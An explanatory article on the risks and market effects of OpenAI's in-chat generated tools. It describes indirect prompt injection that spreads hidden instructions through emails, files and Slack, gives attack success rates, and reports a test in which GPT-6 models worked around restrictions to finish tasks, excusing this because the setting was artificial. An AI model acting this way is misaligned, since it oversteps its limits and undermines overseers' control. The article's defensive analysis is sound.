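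The Lisbon planner would be much less dangerous than that if ChatGPT had access only to public web pages. It would be riskier if the user had connected an email account so that the planner could include flight bookings. According to Cross, OpenAI's testers found attacks in simulated environments in which hidden instructions made GPT agents copy them into email replies, files and Slack messages, where other agents could read them. A planner with no access to those accounts can't spread an attack this way.

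According to the site Blockchain News, OpenAI uses a check called Safe Url to detect attempts to send information from a conversation to a third party. It shows the user what would be sent and blocks the transfer unless the user agrees. The site also reports that the apps companies build for ChatGPT run in sandboxes, closed environments that intercept unexpected communication. It would make sense for OpenAI to run Intelligent UI's tools the same way, though it doesn't appear to have published the details.

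The fixed component library probably helps too. If the model can only choose components and fill in their settings, a hidden instruction might change a button's label but couldn't add a new program to the page. Judging by the retro games, the model may be able to write some code itself, which would weaken this protection. Even a strict library can't stop a hidden instruction from changing which hotel comes first, since the hotel's name is ordinary content.

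### What OpenAI tested before launch

OpenAI's system card *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), which reports its safety tests of the two models, came out on 7 October, the day Intelligent UI launched. It has sections on prompt injection, jailbreaks (attempts to get a model to break its own rules), images, health, false statements, deception and users under 18. None of these sections is about generated interfaces, and OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a separate safety test of them.

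Tests designed for text can miss faults in a tool. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for the previous ChatGPT models, describes a test in which an AI grader with web access checks each response for factual errors. By this measure, GPT-5.6 Sol made roughly 60 per cent fewer errors than its predecessor. But a grader that only reads the screen could miss a wrong formula in a savings calculator.

The prompt injection tests are more relevant, at least for tools that use outside information. In the GPT-5.6 tests, OpenAI put hostile instructions into the material returned by connectors, which link ChatGPT to outside accounts. It used stronger versions of these attacks for web search and for function calls, which the model uses to run other software. The Lisbon planner would be exposed to attacks through web search.

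The table shows how often attacks succeeded. Direct attacks arrive in the user's message, and indirect ones arrive in outside content. The GPT-5.6 figures come from TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). The GPT-6 figures come from Cross, who takes those for indirect attacks from a blog's analysis of the system card, so the indirect-attack figures need more caution.

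| Model | Direct attacks that succeeded | Indirect attacks that succeeded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | About 0.05% | 3.77% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Unknown | 2.94% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.01% | 2.87% |
| GPT-6 Luna | Unknown | 4.20% |

Luna's apparent decline may be due to changes in the tests between the two models. The gap between direct and indirect attacks is easier to believe because it appears in both generations. That gap may partly reflect which attacks OpenAI used in training. The company trained GPT-5.6 Sol using its own attacking model, GPT-Red, which sends a prompt, observes the response and tries again. OpenAI reported a sixfold reduction in failures on its hardest benchmark for direct attacks.

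If the GPT-6 figures are right, about one indirect attack in 35 gets past Sol and one in 24 gets past Luna, the model that free users have. These are rates per attack, and most web pages contain no attack, so they don't show what share of trip planners is compromised. However, an attacker can try many times. If 24 attacks each had an independent 2.87 per cent chance against Sol, at least one would succeed about half the time.

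The risk may already be lower for paying users, who have since moved to GPT-6.2 Sol. OpenAI says the larger GPT-6 Astra is also significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol, but Intelligent UI doesn't work with Astra. Willison thinks defences have improved, though not enough for situations where an attack could do irreversible damage. That seems a sensible standard here, because a leaked inbox is far harder to undo than a planted hotel recommendation.

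A model's score also doesn't cover the software around it. Cross mentions two flaws in Semantic Kernel, Microsoft's toolkit for building AI agents, which the company disclosed in May 2026. They let an injected prompt run unauthorised code because of how the toolkit connected the model's output to other programs. Intelligent UI's compiler is in a similar position, and testing GPT-6 alone wouldn't reveal a flaw in it, though there is no public evidence of one.

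The card also includes a test of how often a model works around a restriction to finish a task, which matters more for agents than for calculators. GPT-6 Sol did so in 28 per cent of cases and Luna in 15.9 per cent, according to *GPT-6向所有用户开放，ChatGPT交互升级* (杨, 2026). The rates for the GPT-5.6 versions were 34 and 27 per cent. OpenAI ran the test at the highest reasoning setting and without its usual outside controls, mostly in low-risk simulations. The models often justified their actions by pointing out that the situation was artificial, so it's hard to tell how they would behave with a real person's accounts.

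### What happens to the numbers people type in

Users may enter their salary into a savings calculator and much more personal data into a household budget. OpenAI's privacy policy for Europe allows the company to use personal data to run and improve its services and to do research. The company can also use the data to personalise ads for Free and Go users, subject to their choices and settings. Individual users can turn off the setting that lets OpenAI train models on their conversations, and OpenAI doesn't train on Business or Enterprise data by default.

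These rules apply to ChatGPT in general, and OpenAI doesn't seem to have published a separate rule for in-chat tools. It isn't clear whether a number typed into a calculator leaves the user's device, because a formula can run entirely in the browser. A checklist that keeps its ticks after a page refresh must store them somewhere, but that could be in the browser or on OpenAI's servers. It is safest to assume that OpenAI treats a salary typed into a calculator the same way as one typed into a message.

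In-chat tools have one privacy advantage. The bill splitter has no database of its own where a stranger could find other people's records. The conversation still stays in the user's ChatGPT history until they delete it. Someone who only wants to see how a pension grows can learn almost as much by entering a rounded salary.

### Flaws in stand-alone apps

A published app with a database can leak data even when every screen looks right. Suppose the family calendar's server holds appointments for fifty families. The page requests one family's appointments and displays them correctly. If the server doesn't check who sent each request, a stranger can get every family's appointments by sending a request directly to the server. The owner would never notice this by using the calendar.

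Researchers have found many kinds of security flaws in a large share of AI-written programs. In *BaxBench*, Vero and colleagues (2025) gave language models 392 tasks that involved writing the server side of an application. They tested whether each program worked, then attacked it. On average, they could break into about half of the programs that worked. Successful attacks are stronger evidence of flaws than a scan for suspicious-looking code.

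Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, asked AI agents to add features to existing open-source projects. ("Vibe coding" means having an AI write software from descriptions, often without reading the code.) In 200 tasks, an agent running Claude 4 Sonnet produced a working solution 61 per cent of the time, but only 10.5 per cent of its solutions were both working and secure, so roughly five out of six working solutions had a security flaw. The researchers chose tasks where human programmers had previously introduced flaws, which makes the rate much higher than it would be for an average request. Giving the agents hints about the likely flaw didn't solve the problem.

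The models in both studies are now old, and GPT-6 very likely writes safer code, so neither percentage is a good estimate for a calendar made in ChatGPT Sites today. But the studies show why a non-programmer's usual test, trying the app to see if it works, isn't enough.

In 2025, Matt Palmer, who worked for Replit, and a colleague scanned 1,645 published apps from the public showcase of Lovable, a competing service that builds web apps from plain descriptions. In 170 of them, about 10 per cent, outsiders could access data that should have been private, including names, email addresses and secret keys for other services. The apps' databases lacked the rules that determine who may read each record. The scan looked mainly for this problem, so the share of apps with any security flaw was probably higher.

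Lovable disputed that the finding was a vulnerability in its product, arguing that customers are responsible for protecting their own apps' data. OpenAI has a similar rule for Sites. The rule is reasonable for professional developers, but a parent who has never heard of database permissions would find it hard to follow.

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had a bigger leak soon after it launched in January 2026. Its creator, Matt Schlicht, had said he didn't write a single line of the code. The security company Wiz found that anyone could read the site's database and change posts. The database contained private messages, 35,000 email addresses and about 1.5 million access tokens, which work like passwords for the agents. Schlicht's team fixed the database within hours of hearing from Wiz. The missing rule wasn't just a beginner's mistake, since Schlicht was an experienced technology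 entrepreneur.

None of these cases involved an in-chat tool. A bill splitter made with Intelligent UI has no customer database to leak, but a ChatGPT Site can have one, so the same kind of mistake is possible there.

New Sites start out private, so a missing rule in a calendar that only five relatives can open exposes it only to those five people. OpenAI also suggests checking the records from a second account, which is useful but tests only what appears on the screen. A stranger who contacts the server directly might still get more data. Before making a Site public, an owner could ask ChatGPT to check the permissions for every kind of record, and could leave out any information that would be harmful to lose.

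### Designs that push people toward a choice

A manipulative design, often called a dark pattern, gets people to do something they might not otherwise choose. Common examples are a charge that appears only at the last step, a countdown that creates false urgency, and an expensive option that is already selected. Language models learn from existing websites, many of which use these tricks.

In *"Create a Fear of Missing Out"*, Krauß and colleagues (2025) had 20 people use ChatGPT, then running GPT-4, to make a product page or checkout for an imaginary shop. The participants then asked for changes to serve an ordinary business goal, such as making a sale more likely. All 20 websites ended up with at least one deceptive design, and the average was five. ChatGPT gave no warnings, and only four participants expressed concern about the results.

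The participants had asked ChatGPT to increase sales, so the experiment doesn't show that it adds these designs to everything. A human designer with the same instructions might well have done something similar. *Hidden Darkness in LLM-Generated Designs* (2025) examined 312 parts of online shops, such as search boxes and product reviews, generated by Claude, GPT, Gemini and Llama. More than a third had at least one dark pattern, most often one that hid important information, limited what users could do or created a sense of urgency. The patterns were more common in parts that affected the company's interests.

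Both studies concern web shops, which have a reason to manipulate their visitors. Someone who asks ChatGPT for a bill splitter is both the maker and the user, so the request contains no sales goal. This probably removes much of the risk of manipulative design. No published experiment seems to have measured how often Intelligent UI produces dark patterns.

A tool can still mislead people without anyone intending it, mainly through its starting values. If a savings calculator opens with a yearly return of 7 per cent, someone who saves $200 a month for 30 years would see a total of about $244,000. At 4 per cent, they would see about $139,000. Both sums are correct, and the user can change the rate, but many people will leave it alone. A bill splitter that opens with a 20 per cent tip has a similar effect on a group that would normally tip 12.5 per cent.

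A fixed library of controls doesn't prevent manipulative defaults. OpenAI's engineers can make sure a slider works, but the model may still choose its starting value. Users can ask ChatGPT to leave important fields blank or to explain each starting value beside its control.

Advertising could make the question more important. OpenAI already shows ads to some Free and Go users, and a trip planner could easily include a sponsored hotel. There's no evidence that OpenAI puts paid results into these tools. If it does, users will need a clear label, since they can't compare the planner with a neutral version.

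### Whether disabled people can use the tools

Many blind people use a screen reader, software that reads a page aloud and lets them operate it from a keyboard. It depends on information in the page's code. In a trip planner with three tabs, the code should identify each tab as a tab and mark which one is open. Otherwise, the user may hear only "Day two" and not know that they can select it.

Suh, Tafreshipour and colleagues (2025), in *Human or LLM?*, compared the accessibility of web code from GPT-4o and an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder, with that of code by human programmers. The models often did better, particularly on basics such as colour contrast and text descriptions of images. They had more trouble with ARIA attributes, which identify a custom control and its state to a screen reader. This weakness matters more for generated tools than for an ordinary article because tools depend heavily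 on controls.

Human-made websites set a low standard for accessibility, though. WebAIM, an accessibility organisation, tested the home pages of a million popular websites in 2025 and found detectable failures on 94.8 per cent. Automatic tests like this also miss many problems, such as inaccurate image descriptions.

A fixed library may help most with accessibility, because a slider that works with a screen reader benefits every tool that includes it, though a badly built one would cause problems in thousands of tools.

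Some accessibility problems depend on how the model puts the parts together. It might use only red and green to separate good offers from bad ones, which many colour-blind people couldn't tell apart, or draw a chart without giving the figures in text. Streaming could also cause problems if new controls appear while a screen reader is partway through the page. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published accessibility tests of Intelligent UI, and none of the reviewers described trying it with a screen reader. For now, disabled users can ask ChatGPT for the same answer in plain text, an option most inaccessible apps don't offer.

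## What is known about the effect on existing apps

There is no good evidence yet that Intelligent UI is making people give up their existing apps. OpenAI hasn't published how many people use the feature, and the available market data ends before the launch on 7 October 2026. That leaves analysts' forecasts, one reviewer's attempt to use ChatGPT instead of phone apps, and figures on how the app market was already changing.

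### Why simple apps might lose users

AI价值官 (2026) argues in *模型长出交互界面，“手搓”AI应用要全面退潮了？* that calculators, to-do lists and trip planners are especially exposed to competition from ChatGPT. Most of them do one job, and people open them only when that job comes up. The article gives the example of someone planning a weekend away, who might use one app for the route, a calculator to divide the costs and a notes app for the packing list. ChatGPT could put all of these in one answer, where the budget changes with the number of travellers.

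The column also mentions apps that calculate body mass index (BMI), which is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres. The formula is the same for everyone and needs no saved data, so it's hard to see why someone who already has ChatGPT open would download an app for it.

Some business subscriptions may be vulnerable for a similar reason. Software as a service (SaaS) is software that customers rent over the internet, and the thinnest products add little more than templates and a fixed screen to another company's AI model. In comments to 虎嗅网 for *聊天框的终结，OpenAI向12亿用户下放GPT-6* (2026), Dai Kun, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, predicted that Intelligent UI would put pressure on many of these thin products. The article's main example is Jasper AI, a marketing-copy company once valued at $1.5 billion, which struggled as ChatGPT took over some of its functions. That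 happened before Intelligent UI existed, and competition from other writing tools may have contributed.

On launch day, 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI's Intelligent UI turns ChatGPT into a live app builder* (2026) predicted that sellers of dashboards and forms would be the first to face pressure. Fortune (2026) had already reported in February that Morgan Stanley described a fear that one AI agent would gather data and tools as needed, so separate apps would disappear. PYMNTS's *UBS Analysts Say AI Models May Replace Some Software Incumbents* reported that UBS analysts heard at an industry conference in April that companies were building their own apps with Claude and ChatGPT.

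### Why established apps might keep their users

The same analysts expect much software to survive. Dai doesn't think Intelligent UI will replace all SaaS, and Yan Bin of the research firm Gartner told 虎嗅网 that business software still depends on industry knowledge and data. The article says a model also can't easily replace complex procedures, permissions and legal compliance.

ChatGPT could probably produce a convincing payroll screen in seconds, but a company also needs every employee's contract, current tax rules and a record of who may approve a pay rise. If the program underpays someone, the company needs a supplier that will fix it. The UBS analysts likewise thought firms that secure and manage corporate data were the safest.

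Habit helps established products too. SMACNA's *Will AI Really Replace Software?* (2026), from a trade association for sheet-metal and air-conditioning contractors, points out that staff already know how to use their software, IT departments have sorted out its security, and managers can predict its cost. This argument is much stronger for accounting software than for a bill splitter, which nobody needs training to use. A phone's built-in calculator has the different advantage of being free and already installed.

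Yan also has doubts about the reliability of generated interfaces. Yan considers them still at a trial stage and says businesses should use them for reference, not for critical decisions. Yan added that OpenAI might change its strategy if use becomes very heavy, even though Luna is relatively cheap to run. Someone who cancels a subscription because ChatGPT does the job free is relying on it staying free.

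The two expectations conflict less than they first appear to. A BMI calculator is almost entirely a formula and a screen, whereas the screen is a small part of what payroll software customers pay for. The harder cases are in between, such as a budgeting app that does simple calculations but holds three years of its users' spending records.

### ChatGPT on 12 everyday tasks

In August 2026, Caddy tried ChatGPT first for any task that would normally call for a phone app. TechRadar's *Can ChatGPT really replace your apps?* reports four passes, four partial passes and four fails. The last column below is a judgement about Intelligent UI, which Caddy couldn't have tested because it came out two months later.

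| Task | Result | Main drawback | Would working controls help? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stopwatch | Fail | Couldn't measure elapsed time | Yes, if the timer works |
| Alarm | Fail | Didn't alert Caddy | Probably not |
| Word game | Partial pass | Clunky to play by message | Yes |
| Star gazing | Partial pass | Needed a clear photo, couldn't follow the moving phone | Probably not |
| Weather | Pass | Needed extra questions for hourly details | Yes |
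| Guided meditation | Fail | Distracting voice, missing instruction | No |
| Calculator | Pass | Slower than pressing keys | Yes |
| Film recommendations | Pass | No film diary or friends' reviews | Probably not |
| Maps | Partial pass | Slow, no live navigation | Only for planning |
| Food delivery | Fail | Suggested closed restaurants | No |
| Spanish practice | Partial pass | Glitches, correct answer marked wrong | Probably not |
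| Plant identification | Pass | Lacked some features of dedicated apps | Perhaps |

Caddy often missed having the apps' screens, even when ChatGPT's answers were right. Intelligent UI addresses this complaint, so ChatGPT would probably do better now on the word game, the calculator and the weather than it did in the trial.

The alarm had a different problem, which was that the phone didn't alert Caddy. When the time was up, ChatGPT posted a message in the chat and sent an email that went to the spam folder. A better-looking alarm clock in the chat wouldn't fix this, because an alarm has to reach someone who isn't looking at the chat. Food delivery failed because ChatGPT lacked accurate information. Every restaurant in the first set was closed, and the replacements were small places that don't appear on delivery apps.

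Caddy concluded that AI can already do much of what information apps do, and imagined utilities remaining part of the phone's operating system. AI价值官 listed simple utilities among the first apps to suffer. I think both are partly right, because "utility" covers very different programs. A calculator needs only the numbers someone types in, while an alarm needs access to the phone. Caddy also noted that an AI built into the operating system could have that access, so AI's failures at tasks like setting alarms may not last.

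### How many people use the feature

ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users include everyone who uses it for any purpose, and no published figure shows how many of them use in-chat tools. If 1 per cent used one in a given week, that would be 12 million people; 20 per cent would be 240 million.

A post on X about the launch received more than 21,500 impressions, which 24/7 Wall St. cites as a sign that investors and technologists had noticed. Impressions count how often the post appeared on people's screens and don't measure use.

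A count of users from OpenAI would be useful but easy to misread, because ChatGPT can add controls without being asked. Someone who asked how a bicycle works and got a clickable picture would count as a user even if they hadn't replaced any app. It would be more informative to know how many people changed a setting or entered a number, and whether they then opened their other apps less often.

### More new apps, but few extra downloads

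Before the launch, AI seemed to be adding to the supply of stand-alone apps. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) counted between 30,000 and 50,000 new iPhone and iPad apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 a month by April 2026. New releases on Google Play, the main Android store, fell to about 42,000 a month by January 2025, then recovered to about 60,000. The timing fits the spread of AI coding agents, though some of the new apps may have been built to meet demand for AI products.

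The analytics firm Sensor Tower has similar estimates for Apple's store, with about 600,000 new apps in all of 2025 and 560,000 in the first half of 2026 (Sellers, 2026, *The number of new apps released in the App Store grew 30%*). The half-year figure was double that of a year earlier, but downloads rose by only 2 per cent (Mendes, 2026, *App Store added nearly as many new apps in H1 2026*).

The new apps didn't attract a larger total audience. Demirer and colleagues added up the ratings that each month's new iOS apps received in their first three months, and found that the total was roughly stable between 2024 and 2025. The share of apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79 to 86 per cent. They suggest this may be because many of the new apps are poor, or because people have trouble finding the good ones. They also caution that their data covers barely a year of AI coding agents,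 and that ratings are an imperfect measure of how much people value an app.

The number of apps with at least ten ratings can also rise while their share of releases falls. If monthly releases went from 40,000 to 80,000 and the share fell from 21 to 14 per cent, the number would rise from 8,400 to 11,200. And an app might never get ten ratings even if five relatives use it every day.

These findings give reason to doubt that easier app-making automatically takes users from established apps, but they are a weaker guide to in-chat tools. A new app in a store competes for attention with thousands of others, while ChatGPT can offer a bill splitter to someone who has just asked for help with a bill. If new apps struggled mainly because people didn't find them, in-chat tools largely avoid that problem, but they could still struggle if their quality is poor.

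### What people spend on apps

Spending figures also cover the period before the launch. Schwarzenbach's *App Store-Umsätze* (2026) gives Sensor Tower's worldwide estimates for the second quarter, and 吳's *AI應用顛覆App市場生態 ChatGPT躍全球營收冠軍、手遊面臨挑戰* (2026) gives those for the third. Mobilegamer.biz's *Apple reportedly saw US App Store spending fall for the first time* (2026) gives the US figure, and its *Apple says mobile gaming headwinds held App Store performance flat* (2026) reports Apple's own account.

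| Measure | Period in 2026 | Change from a year earlier | Possible explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue from non-game apps, worldwide | April–June | Up 14.6% | Growth of AI apps |
| Spending in Apple's US store | April–June | Down 6% | Payments outside the store |
| App downloads, worldwide | July–September | Up 0.1% | A mature market |
| Revenue from tool apps, worldwide | July–September | Up 27% | More subscribers or higher prices |
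| Apple's App Store overall | July–September | About the same | Weak games, changed store rules |

The 6 per cent fall was the first in the decade that Sensor Tower had tracked US spending. Sensor Tower largely attributes it to Apple's legal fight with the games company Epic, rather than to AI. The dispute forced Apple to let developers send customers elsewhere to pay. Someone who buys the same subscription on the developer's website keeps the app, but the store's figures no longer include their payment.

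The growth in tool apps' revenue is weak evidence against the theory that AI is replacing simple utilities, because many of these apps are free and revenue is a poor measure of their use. A category can also grow while most of its older apps shrink. Suppose AI assistants earn 20 of every 100 dollars in a category. If their revenue triples and the other apps' revenue falls by 10 per cent, the category grows by 32 per cent. Something similar may have happened to US productivity apps. Their revenue roughly doubled, driven by ChatGPT and Claude, while general assistants put pressure on specialised tools such as the writing aid Grammarly, according to 虎嗅网's *AI正在制造App过剩时代* (2026).

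ChatGPT overtook TikTok as the world's highest-earning app in the third quarter. The established travel companies Expedia and Booking Holdings were its largest and third-largest advertisers that quarter, 吳 reports. They seem to regard people who plan trips in ChatGPT as potential customers, which is plausible, since those people still need hotel rooms.

The next quarter's totals won't show much about the effect of in-chat tools either, because Apple's finance chief, Kevan Parekh, already expects the weakness in games to continue through December. Comparing downloads of different kinds of app would be a better test. If, for example, bill splitters lost 12 per cent of their downloads after the launch and alarm clocks lost 4 per cent, the 8-point difference might be partly due to in-chat tools, though a change in how often people eat out could also cause it.

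### Share prices of software companies

Software shares fell by about 35 per cent between July 2025 and April 2026, according to Morningstar's *AI in Software Industry*. Intelligent UI launched six months after the fall ended, so it can't have been the cause. Investors were reacting to AI more generally. Morningstar's *What Top Investors Think of the US Software Apocalypse* describes how the argument grew sharper in February after Anthropic released new tools. Fund managers disagreed strongly about which companies were protected.

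Share prices also reflect what investors expect, so the fall doesn't show that customers had left. In a note quoted by Deccan Herald, JP Morgan strategists thought the market was pricing in worst-case disruption that was unlikely to arrive within three to six months. Sales and cancellation figures from companies that sell simple forms and dashboards would be more direct evidence, particularly figures for the months after October.

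### Apple's rules on apps that make apps

Apple's store rules could limit how far ChatGPT replaces other apps on an iPhone. Hacklines' *Fixing Section 2.5.2* reproduces a long-standing rule that apps may not download or run code that adds or changes features. According to The Coders Blog's *App Store Enforcement*, a fairly weak source, Apple applied its restrictions to two app-building services in 2026, proposing that Replit open previews of generated apps in an outside browser and asking Vibecode to stop generating software for Apple devices.

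Apple's *App Review Guidelines* are less restrictive for chatbots, which they cover in a separate section, 4.7, along with mini apps and mini games. Under an older copy of the guidelines on cur.at, apps may offer such software, including HTML5 mini apps, even when it isn't built into the app that Apple reviewed. The company offering the software is responsible for ensuring that it all follows the guidelines.

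Apple revised its App Store guidelines on 16 October 2026, nine days after Intelligent UI launched. *Apple’s new App Store rules crack down on AI nudification* (Mendes, 2026) describes changes aimed at harmful content and deceptive review practices. *Apple's App Store rules now require apps to remove AI intimate imagery* (Rijo, 2026) reports that they include a new rule, 2.5.19, against bait-and-switch apps. The term usually refers to an app that passes review as one thing and then becomes another, which seems a poor description of a calculator that appears at the user's request.

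Apple doesn't appear to have said publicly whether it considers an in-chat tool a mini app, new code or part of a chatbot's answer. If it counts as a mini app, OpenAI would be responsible for every game and calculator that ChatGPT makes on an iPhone, including those that nobody at either company has seen.
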